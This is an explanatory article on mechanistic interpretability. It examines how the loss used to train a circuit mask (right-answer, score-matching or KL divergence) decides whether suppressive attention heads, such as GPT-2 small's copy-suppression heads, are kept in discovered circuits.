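# How the training objective of a learned circuit mask decides whether suppressive components are found

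## Masks, circuits and the problem of components that lower the answer's score

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through the computations inside it. Much of its work on language models is circuit discovery, in which researchers pick one narrow behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and look for the small part of the network that produces it. One way to find that part is to learn a mask, a list of numbers with one entry per component, where 1 keeps the component and 0 replaces its output with an uninformative value. An optimiser adjusts the mask until a few components are enough to produce the behaviour, and those components are the proposed circuit.

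Whether a circuit counts as sufficient depends on the training objective, which can reward the masked model for giving the right answer or for matching the full model's output. These goals differ because some components of a language model lower the right answer's score, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher on the task than the full model it is meant to explain.

### How components add up to a score

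A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's embedding. Attention heads move information between positions, and MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) transform it within a position. Each component takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own term.

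After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives the model's probabilities for the next token. If we ignore a normalisation step just before the unembedding, each logit is a sum with one term per component. Some of those terms can be negative, so one head may lower a logit that other heads raise.

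### The running example

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. The likely wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over more than 100,000 prompts, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average. The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and its mean probability was 49%.

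The first of these figures is the logit difference, the most common task score in this literature. On a prompt where it is exactly 3.56, the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e to the power 3.56). If the correct name has 49% of the probability, the wrong name has about 1.4%, and roughly half is on other tokens, which does not affect the logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends the logit difference because contributions to it roughly add up, whereas probability is exponential in the logits and so exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere.

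A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do something similar, and sorted them into seven classes. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.)

- Three duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the name has occurred before.
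- Two previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token right after it.
- Four induction heads use that copied information to produce the same duplication signal by a second route.
- Four S-inhibition heads carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers' attention away from "John".
- Three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.
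- Two negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names, but lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Eight backup name mover heads contribute little in the intact model and take over the copying when the name movers are out of action.

Wang and colleagues found the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, in the same experiment as the name movers. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and recorded the change in logit difference. The logit difference dropped sharply when they replaced the contribution of a name mover, but rose when they replaced that of a negative head.

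### Circuits, edges and ablation

Researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are components, usually heads and MLP layers. An edge connects a node to a later node that takes its output as input. Because every output stays in the residual stream, a head in layer 2 has edges to nodes in layer 11 as well as layer 3. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for the chosen behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 1,041 in the IOI circuit. A mask over edges is finer than a mask over nodes because it can preserve a head's effect on one later node and cut its effect on another.

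Leaving a component out takes some care. Later components receive a sum, and something has to stand in for the missing term. The general name for this replacement is ablation, and there are three usual choices:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. It erases whatever varies across the set and leaves whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, because an average over IOI prompts would still have carried the information that some name occurs twice.
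- Resampling uses the component's output on another prompt, often the same sentence with a name changed. The replacement is then a value that the component really does take on some input.

Whatever the choice, the kept components still compute, but their inputs have been partly replaced. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* The circuit being tested runs under conditions that never occur in the intact model.

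### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's. Their circuit's logit difference was 0.46 (13%) below the full model's 3.56.

A later convention also takes account of what the model scores with nothing kept at all. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define normalised faithfulness as

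faithfulness = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) / (full-model score − empty-circuit score)

where the score is a logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it reaches the full model's score. Neither number is a limit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports values as low as −0.47 and as high as 1.25. A value above 1 is an overshoot: the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the model does.

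The other common yardstick compares whole output distributions. If P is the full model's distribution over the next token and Q is the circuit's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Each token's term carries the weight P(v), so a mismatch on tokens that the full model considers likely counts most. Overshoot brings no gain here, because too much confidence in "Mary" is a departure from P just as too little is. *MechRL* (2026) rescales the divergence so that the empty circuit scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1, and on that scale no circuit can do better than 1.

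Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" both for finding the components that help the model at the task and for finding every component with a measurable effect on the task, including harmful ones. The benchmark uses CPR to score the first aim and CMD to score the second.

Both kinds of score should be read cautiously. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method can change faithfulness scores substantially. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally sized circuits produced by four discovery methods on four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL faithfulness score agreed less often with the model's answers on unseen prompts.

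### How a mask is learned

Choosing a circuit means choosing a subset, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small alone allow 2 to the power 144 subsets, about 2 × 10^43. Nobody can try them all. Mask learning gets round this by letting each entry of the mask take any value between 0 and 1 during training. The entry then acts as a gate z on its component:

output passed on = z · (component's own output) + (1 − z) · (replacement value)

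At z = 1 the component works normally, and at z = 0 it is ablated. In between, later components receive a blend of its original and replacement outputs. This blend changes smoothly with z, so gradient descent can adjust z to improve the result. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) put such a gate on every edge, so each later component receives its own mixture of original and replaced inputs.

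With resampling as the ablation, one training step runs roughly as follows. The full model processes a second prompt, and the program stores each component's output there as its replacement value. The masked model then processes the original prompt with the gates at their current settings, and a loss function turns its output into a number to minimise. If the target is the full model's behaviour, the full model must process the original prompt too. The program adds a sparsity penalty of λ for each component kept, because the loss alone would do little to remove harmless components. Backpropagation computes the slope of the total with respect to each gate, and the optimiser adjusts the gates slightly to reduce the total, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

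A gate that settles at 0.4 neither fully keeps nor fully removes its component, so it doesn't define a circuit. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, addressed this by sampling each gate from the "hard concrete" distribution, which Bhaskar and colleagues also use. The program adds random noise to a learned parameter, squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1, stretches that range to −0.1 to 1.1, and then clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Many sampled gates are therefore exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probability that a gate is above zero is a smooth function of the learned parameter, so the sparsity term can penalize that probability directly.

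At the end of training, the gates become binary. Bhaskar and colleagues keep the edges whose gate value exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 and drop the rest. Rounding changes the network, so the circuit should be scored after rounding.

### Two losses, two circuits

In this procedure, only the loss specifies which behaviour the circuit should have. Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT, an early language model, encodes properties such as parts of speech, so they looked for a subnetwork that predicts those properties accurately. Their loss rewarded correct labels, which suits that question. When Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuit discovery, they replaced the label loss with the KL divergence from the full model's output. They also replaced the zeros with outputs from a second prompt.

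A small invented example shows how much that substitution can matter. Suppose a model chooses between only two tokens. Its supporting heads add 5 to the logit difference, two suppressive heads together subtract 1.5, and the empty circuit scores 0. Suppose also that removing one head doesn't change what the others do, though in real models it often does. Logarithms are natural, and the right-answer loss is minus the log of the correct token's probability.

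| Circuit | Logit difference | Right-answer loss | KL from full model | Normalised faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Without the two suppressive heads | 5.0 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 1.43 |

Under the right-answer loss, the smaller circuit has a lower loss even with no sparsity penalty, and any penalty widens the gap, so no value of λ will restore the suppressive heads. Under KL divergence, removing them raises the divergence by 0.021 and lowers the penalty by 2λ, so the optimiser keeps them when λ is below about 0.01 and removes them when it is higher. Training the circuit to match the full model's output therefore favours keeping suppression, but only weakly in this example, because both circuits are already nearly certain of the answer.

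The experiments of Conmy and colleagues fit this pattern, although their main algorithm removes edges one at a time instead of training gates. Their IOI runs did not recover the negative heads when the objective was logit difference.

The problem is not limited to one task in one old model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes heads that a model uses to learn a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. When all heads outside a named set of 79 were replaced at the final position, the model kept about 60% of its margin. A later set of 189 heads did better than the intact model. The paper's proposed explanation is that the late heads left out of the circuit, on balance, lower the answer's score.

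Right-answer objectives are still in use. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train their masks by maximising the logit difference, and note that normalised faithfulness can then go far above 1. Other recent methods combine a right-answer loss with KL divergence. *S^3martCirc* (2026) weights KL divergence by α and the right-answer loss by 1 − α, so any α below 1 leaves some reward for dropping a suppressive head. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) adds to the KL term a penalty that falls to zero once the correct answer leads the competing answer by a fixed margin. Past that margin, dropping suppressive heads no longer reduces the penalty.

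## What suppressive heads do and what a circuit loses without them

A right-answer objective discards heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small because they lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer. How much the circuit loses without them depends on what the two heads do elsewhere. If they are leftovers of training with no function, a circuit without them is a cleaner account of the task.

Wang and colleagues replaced only each head's direct contribution to the logits, using a technique they call path patching. The rise in logit difference therefore reflects the direct effects of heads 10.7 and 11.10, not their effects through later heads.

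Wang and colleagues then tested what the heads write in general. An attention head's QK (query-key) circuit determines which earlier tokens it attends to, and its OV (output-value) circuit determines what it writes when it attends to one. They passed the residual stream at a name through a head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and counted how often the same name was among the five highest logits. For the name movers, it was more than 95% of the time. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, they flipped the sign of the OV matrix first, and the name was in the top five 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head, so these two heads in effect do the opposite of name movers and lower the logit of the name they attend to.

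Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability the model gave the next token. If a model raises the probability of its top token from 90% to 99%, the loss falls by 0.095 when that token is right. When it is wrong, the loss rises by 2.3, because every other token's probability has shrunk tenfold. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the token is right more than 96% of the time. IOI prompts are a poor test of this guess because the model gives the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

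### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a large collection of ordinary web pages. They found that the head mostly follows one rule, which has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
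3. The head writes against "love", which lowers its logit and lets "war" win.

On an IOI prompt, the same steps apply to "Mary". The name movers predict it, head 10.7 attends back to it, and its logit drops. The task score falls as a side effect, because the head follows a general rule of suppressing copying, even on prompts where copying is correct.

To check the rule on real text, McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of predictions where the head had the largest effect, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. All three steps were present in 80% of a sample of these predictions. The repeated token was among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input, its earlier occurrence was among the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. The head also suppresses close variants of a word, so attending to "prisons"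 lowers the logit of "prison".

The head's weights provide evidence that does not depend on a sample of text. McDougall and colleagues computed two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

OV table = W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

QK table = W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

Here W_E is the embedding matrix, MLP0 is the first MLP layer, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and W_OV and W_QK are the head's matrices. Each column of the OV table lists the logits that the head adds to every token when it attends to one token. For 84.70% of tokens, the effect on the attended token is among the ten most negative of the roughly 50,000 entries in its column. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". In 78.24% of the cases on OpenWebText where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed.

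A row of the QK table shows how strongly the head would attend to each token if the residual stream held only a prediction of one token. In 95.72% of rows, the highest score belongs to the predicted token. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might just be matching similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the current token in place of the predicted one, and the match was much weaker.

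These tables describe idealised inputs. To measure how much of the head's real effect the rule covers, McDougall and colleagues stripped the head of everything except copy suppression. At each position they kept only what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model already predicted most strongly there. Of that, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit, and they replaced the discarded reads with averages. They then computed

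share explained = 1 − D_stripped / D_removed

where D_stripped is the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and those with the stripped head, averaged over OpenWebText. D_removed is the same average when the head's whole direct effect gives way to a mean. If copy suppression were all that the head did, D_stripped would be zero and the share would be 1. It came out at 0.769. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only where it reads gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes.

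The 76.9% figure is less exact than it looks. The same procedure gives more than 50% for many other heads in the last three layers, although 10.7 scores highest. The result also depends on the measure. The stripped head recovers 82% of the effect on average loss, but only 45% when measured by the size of the change on each prediction, regardless of direction. In a post that accompanies the paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing name the head's input as the main gap in their account. When they reduced that input to the directions of the predicted tokens, performance fell significantly, so the head must also be reading something else.

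*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the model's weight matrices into small interpretable parts and finds that the other negative head, 11.10, relies on the signal from S-inhibition head 8.6 to attend to "Mary". The same signal steers the name movers. McDougall and colleagues instead trace the negative heads' attention on this task to the name movers themselves, so the two accounts differ on the input.

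### Suppressing the answer and suppressing its rival

Copy suppression is a mechanism, whereas "negative head" only means that removing the head raises the task score. A logit difference contains two logits, so a head can affect it directly in four ways, by raising or lowering either logit. The examples in the lower row come from Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training.

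| | Head raises the logit | Head lowers the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | Helps the score: name movers in GPT-2 small | Hurts the score: 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small |
| Repeated name | Hurts the score: copying heads in Pythia-160M early in training | Helps the score: head 8.9 in Pythia-160M after training |

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the IOI task through Pythia's training. In the finished 160M model, they replaced each head's output in turn with its average over prompts built from the same template. Replacing head 8.9 (L8H9 in their notation) had the largest effect, cutting the logit difference from 3.790 to 1.131, although the model still preferred the right name on 77.7% of prompts. From the final position, this head places 93% of its attention on the second "John" and writes strongly against that name.

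Dahiya and Blondin chose this head because replacing it did the most damage, so the drop probably overstates its importance. A separate test supports the same role. At training step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-160M still tends to give the repeated name a higher logit, with a logit difference of −0.753 and an accuracy of 31.7%. When they copied the final weights of head 8.9 into that early model and changed nothing else, the logit difference rose to 0.849 and accuracy to 68.7%.

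The early model also contains heads that copy "John" towards the output. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of a selected set of these heads with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference rose by 0.804. As a group, the selected heads therefore lower the logit difference, even though they promote a token.

Suppression can also act on attention. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on that name and, more importantly, the position where it first occurs. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and the logit difference fell. Whether a head helps or hurts on one task is weak evidence of its effect on others. Head 8.10, one of the S-inhibition heads, helps on IOI, but McDougall and colleagues list it among the negative heads on web text.

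An objective that rewards the right answer favors keeping the S-inhibition heads and Pythia's head 8.9, because the score falls without them. Of the two kinds of suppression, it misses only the kind that lowers the rewarded answer. It also discards heads that promote the rival answer, so an overshoot alone does not prove that a circuit lacks suppressive heads.

### What a circuit without them leaves out

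Most evidence on what suppressive heads contribute comes from removing them from the full model. Applying that evidence to a learned circuit usually requires a further inference.

The best-measured loss occurs on prompts where copying gives the wrong answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model repeated the false answer in 96% of cases. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the false token ("Google" in this example) and lower its logit, and they account for about 70% of the head contributions that favour the true answer over the false one. Ablating both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying their attention to the false token by five raised it to about 50%.

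So the two heads that hurt on IOI help here, if "Apple" counts as correct. They behave the same way in both cases, and whether they help or hurt depends on which token is rewarded.

Two replications support the result and narrow its meaning. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the wording of both sentences. In all nine combinations, zeroing the heads' attention to the false token reduced the number of true answers, for example from 2,186 to 506 out of 10,000. The paper also tested prompts containing the true statement instead of the false one. Strengthening the heads then reduced the share of true completions to below 90% with a fivefold boost and below 70% with a tenfold one, which would not happen if the heads targeted falsehoods. The heads suppress copying in general, which helps only when the prompt's statement is false.

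The heads do not supply the fact themselves either. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". With a tenfold boost, Campregher and colleagues got the true answer on 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the rest. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that GPT-2 small completes only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts correctly even without the false statement, though Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only prompts it gets right. On a corrected set, the fivefold boost still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

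All of these interventions act on the intact model. Someone who learned an IOI mask with a right-answer loss and used the resulting circuit to predict what GPT-2 small does after a false statement would presumably overestimate how much the model copies. This is an inference from the ablations.

The effect also appears on ordinary text, though it is small. McDougall and colleagues found that removing 10.7's direct effect raises the average loss on OpenWebText by about 0.010, from about 3.03. Although the head helps on average, it makes the loss worse on almost as many predictions as it improves. Most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 small have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, so it is easy to find a set of prompts on which a useful head does harm.

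The heads' effect on confidence is harder to assess. McDougall and colleagues measured how each head's direct output changes the entropy of the final prediction, which is higher when probability is spread over more tokens. Most heads lower entropy, but head 10.7 raises it more than any other, as hedging would require. They also scored overconfidence on a scale from 0, where the model's probabilities match how often it is right, to 1, where it is perfectly overconfident. Their plot shows head 10.7 lowering this score. Yet they write that removing the head shifts the model from overconfident to underconfident, when removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The entropy result is safer to rely on. A learned circuit without such heads would plausibly be badly calibrated, but this is an inference.

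Even if these heads do affect confidence, that would not explain why training produced them. McDougall and colleagues consider three explanations: the heads may limit overconfidence, correct early layers that copy too readily, or cancel a tendency to repeat the current token that arises when embedding and unembedding share a matrix. Negative heads also occur in models without a shared matrix, which counts against the third as a general explanation. The heads suppress function words only weakly, which is consistent with all three explanations.

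Leaving the negative heads out of a circuit also removes part of the reason why ablating the name movers does so little damage. When the name movers no longer promote "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress, so they hold the score down less. McDougall and colleagues found that this effect accounted for 39% of the self-repair they observed on IOI in the full model.

Wang and colleagues tested this directly by comparing their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that had no negative or backup heads. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46, so faithfulness gives no reason to prefer the larger one. They then removed the same heads from the simple circuit and the full model, choosing them at random or by class. The full model kept much more of its score, so the simple circuit matched it only when no heads were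 removed. Because the simple circuit lacks backup heads as well as negative ones, the experiment cannot show how much of the gap is due to missing suppression.

### Larger and newer models

There is good evidence of suppression in models somewhat larger than GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and similar in design, which strengthens the case for including it in circuits. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several model families on how much they suppress the correct name on IOI and how much they suppress the expected next token in a repeated random sequence. Among heads where both scores were positive, the two rose together, in models up to Pythia-6.9B. Heads that look specialised for one task may therefore be following a general rule. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that copy-suppression heads appear at similar points in training in Pythia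 models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) looks for heads that suppress the right answer on IOI. Each head must attend to the correct name, contribute negatively to its score and have weights that fit the copy-suppression pattern. The study measures the combined effect of these heads in four Pythia models between 410M and 6.9B. When it blocks the input they receive from the heads that retrieve the answer, they suppress the answer less, as expected from the mechanism in GPT-2 small. Its analysis of training only tracks how measurements change together across checkpoints, so it does not show what makes the suppression develop.

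Heads that suppress the rival also appear in other models. Dahiya and Blondin found a counterpart to head 8.9 in both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, where replacing that one head reduced the logit difference by 1.76 and 1.59, respectively. In two independently trained GPT-2 models, replacing the suppressing heads reduced the difference by 1.93 and 1.51.

At 6.9 billion parameters, the effect of some heads no longer has a fixed sign. Campregher and colleagues found that head 24.5 of Pythia-6.9B promotes the copied false token when the answer is a location and the true one when it is a language. The head's effect is often large on single prompts but averages close to zero over all of them. An objective averaged over such a mixture of prompts could easily miss the head, whichever token the objective rewards.

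The evidence is less clear for models other than Pythia. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppression heads in Llama-2 7B and 13B on ordinary text, but their direct effects were much weaker than in smaller models. On IOI, the heads in these models did not divide into positive and negative ones. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the work more widely. Dotsinski and colleagues had a similar difficulty with false statements in Llama 3.1 8B, where boosting the two heads that most favoured the true answer raised its share only from 15% to 22%. They looked for heads by reading each head's output directly through the unembedding, which may be unreliable in larger models, so they may have missed specialised heads.

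The newest evidence concerns negation, where adding "not" to a prompt makes the original answer wrong. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studies Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. The study took the part of head 31.13's output that comes from the answer's tokens and restored it to its value without the negation. The original answer became about 14% more probable, so the head normally suppresses it. Restoring five selected heads together closed 21.4% of the gap between the two answers, against 2.1% for random sets of heads. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the contrast was weaker, at 29.5% against 12.0%. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also finds attention layers that suppress the original answer, but promoting the new answer contributes more.

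These negation heads suppress an answer that has become wrong, so an objective that rewards the right answer should keep them. There is clear evidence of heads that suppress the rewarded answer itself only in models up to Pythia-6.9B.

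## Choosing the loss: right answers, matched scores or matched output distributions

During training, the gradient of the loss moves a suppressive head's gate up or down, so we can work out how each loss affects such a head with a little algebra, without training a mask.

Take the invented two-token model from the first section and reduce it to two heads. Head A adds 5.0 to the logit difference and head N subtracts 1.5, so the full model scores 3.5. GPT-2 small's average on IOI is about the same. If an ablated head contributes nothing, the masked model's logit difference is

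d = 5.0 · z_A − 1.5 · z_N

where z_A and z_N are the two gates. The loss L depends on the gates only through d, so by the chain rule

slope of L with respect to z_N = −1.5 · L′(d)

where L′(d) is the slope of the loss with respect to d. Gradient descent moves a gate against its slope. N's gate therefore falls wherever L′(d) is negative, which means wherever a higher score still lowers the loss. It rises only where L′(d) is positive. A loss can protect N only if it gets worse when the circuit overshoots the full model.

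In the table, s(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) is the probability of the correct token, P is the full model's distribution, and Q is the circuit's. Cross-entropy and KL divergence are calculated with natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat.

| Loss | L′(d) | At d = 3.5 (N kept) | At d = 5.0 (N removed) | Change in loss when N is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised logit difference, −d | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
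| Cross-entropy, −log s(d) | −(1 − s(d)) | −0.029 | −0.007 | −0.023 |
| Absolute gap, \|d − 3.5\| | −1 below 3.5, +1 above | corner | +1 | +1.5 |
| Squared gap, (d − 3.5)² | 2(d − 3.5) | 0 | +3 | +2.25 |
| KL(P ‖ Q), model to circuit | s(d) − s(3.5) | 0 | +0.023 | +0.021 |
| KL(Q ‖ P), circuit to model | s(d)(1 − s(d))(d − 3.5) | 0 | +0.010 | +0.013 |

In a real model, heads also affect one another, so the argument about signs applies to the head's total effect on d at the current gate settings.

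### Rewarding the right answer

Maximising the logit difference d pushes N's gate down equally hard at every score, because the loss −d has no minimum. Cross-entropy, the usual task loss, also pushes the gate down at every score, with or without a sparsity penalty.

The two losses differ in strength. The size of cross-entropy's slope equals the probability that the circuit still gives to the wrong token, so it shrinks as the circuit becomes more confident. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes the same saturation in the log-probability, which hardly rises once the correct answer is the model's top guess. In the example, the slope is −0.5 when the tokens are level and −0.029 at the full model's score. Cross-entropy therefore pushes hardest to prune N on prompts where the circuit is unsure. Even where the slope is weak, the sparsity penalty also pushes toward removing N.

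The logit difference is good at detecting negative heads when used as a metric. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran GPT-2 small on IOI prompts with the second "John" replaced by "Mary". They then restored one head's original output at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. The logit difference and KL divergence each detected both negative name movers, whereas the probability of the answer detected only one. That probability is presumably already low on the altered prompts, so a suppressive head can't lower it much further.

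Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it can detect suppressive heads. Their advice is about measuring a head's effect. When a mask is instead trained to maximize the logit difference, training favors removing these heads because they lower it.

### Matching the full model's score

The simplest fix is to penalise the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's. With N removed, the absolute gap is 1.5 and the squared gap is 2.25. Both slopes are positive, so gradient descent restores N to the circuit.

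These figures cannot be compared directly with 0.021 nats of KL, because the losses have different units and a user would choose a different penalty for each. A fairer comparison divides the increase in loss from removing N by the increase from removing A. The ratio is 30% for the absolute gap, 9% for the squared gap and 1.4% for KL(P ‖ Q). A penalty large enough to remove minor components is therefore much more likely to remove N as well under KL than under either gap.

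Matching the score protects N only while the circuit's score is above the target. Suppose the sparsity penalty has already lowered A's gate to 0.8, so that A adds 4.0. With N fully on, the circuit scores 2.5, and removing N raises the score to 4.0, which is closer to the target of 3.5. The squared gap falls from 1.00 to 0.25, and KL falls from 0.020 to 0.003. Every loss in the table now pushes N's gate down, including those meant to protect it. If rounding later sets A's gate back to 1, the score rises to 5.0, and N is no longer there to lower it.

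Errors can also cancel when every gate is fully on or off. Suppose two heads that add 3.5 and 1.5 replace A. The first of these alone scores exactly 3.5, the same as all three heads together. A circuit with only that head therefore has zero loss under every matching objective, and any sparsity penalty makes it the best solution. Wang and colleagues' simpler IOI circuit is a real example of a circuit that matches well without suppressive components.

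Comparing only average scores can also miss errors on individual prompts. If the full model scores 3.5 on each of two prompts and the circuit scores 5.0 and 2.0, the averages match even though the circuit is off by 1.5 on each prompt. A loss that compares only the averages would be zero here, while one that squares the difference on each prompt before averaging would be 2.25. Comparing prompt by prompt also helps detect cancelling heads if some prompts make those heads behave differently, such as prompts where copying a name gives the wrong answer.

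### Matching the output distribution

KL divergence needs neither a labelled answer nor a wrong answer to compare it with. Its weakness is that it penalizes small mismatches only lightly.

With every gate at 1, the circuit is the full model, and the slope of KL is zero for every component. The sparsity penalty is then the only force on the gates, and it lowers N's gate as readily as any other. KL begins to resist only after the output has changed. Near the match it grows with the square of the error:

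KL(P ‖ Q) ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · (d − 3.5)²

where p = s(3.5) = 0.971 is the full model's probability for the correct token. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is undecided and tiny when it is confident. Suppose N subtracts 1.5 in each of three models that differ only in their final score. Removing it costs 0.26 nats where the full model's logit difference is 0, 0.021 where it is 3.5, and 0.0018 where it is 6. The same head doing the same thing is over a hundred times cheaper to drop on the last prompt than on the first.

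Models are often confident on clean task prompts, because researchers choose prompts that the model gets right. It would make sense to add prompts on which the model is less confident when looking for suppression.

Reversing the divergence reduces the penalty for removing N in this example from 0.021 to 0.013 nats. KL(Q ‖ P) weights each token by the circuit's probability instead of the model's. Without N, the circuit gives the wrong token a probability of only 0.7%, compared with the model's 2.9%, so the token on which they differ most gets less weight.

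Values this small also make numerical precision a concern. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) documents errors in PyTorch's standard KL function. In one test, that function gave the correctly rounded result for 52.5% of the loss terms and 74.9% of the gradient terms. The paper's replacement computes KL directly from the logits, and when the logits are equal it returns exactly zero for both the loss and its gradient. Most rounding errors are probably too small to change whether the mask keeps a head, but computing KL at higher precision takes little extra work.

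Some methods deliberately accept a higher KL in exchange for a sparser circuit. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports this trade-off when training with an added term that limits how much information passes through the masked model. A head whose removal raises KL by 0.021 nats is an obvious candidate for removal under such an objective.

### What a second token cannot stand in for

The two-token example leaves out every token except the two names, although the others hold roughly half of GPT-2 small's probability on IOI. In the full calculation, the slope of KL with respect to the circuit's logit for a token v is Q(v) − P(v). If N adds n(v) to that logit, then

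slope of KL with respect to z_N = Σ (Q(v) − P(v)) · n(v)

summed over the vocabulary. Which tokens a head acts on now matters, as well as how far it moves the logit difference.

On a prompt where "Mary" has 49% of the probability and "John" about 1.5%, the logit difference is again 3.5. If N lowers only the logit of "Mary", by 1.5, removing it raises her probability to 81% and produces a KL divergence of 0.26 nats. This is twelve times the two-token figure because the model strongly preferred "Mary" to "John" but was far from certain of its next token. If N instead raises only the logit of "John" by 1.5, removing it changes the logit difference by the same amount but produces a KL divergence of just 0.011 nats, because "John" already had little probability.

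The squared gap is 2.25 in both cases. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that a logit difference may change because of either answer's logit, and a loss that matches the difference can't distinguish the two causes. Full-vocabulary KL mostly removes this ambiguity, so it may protect heads such as 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of a likely name, much better than the two-token example suggests.

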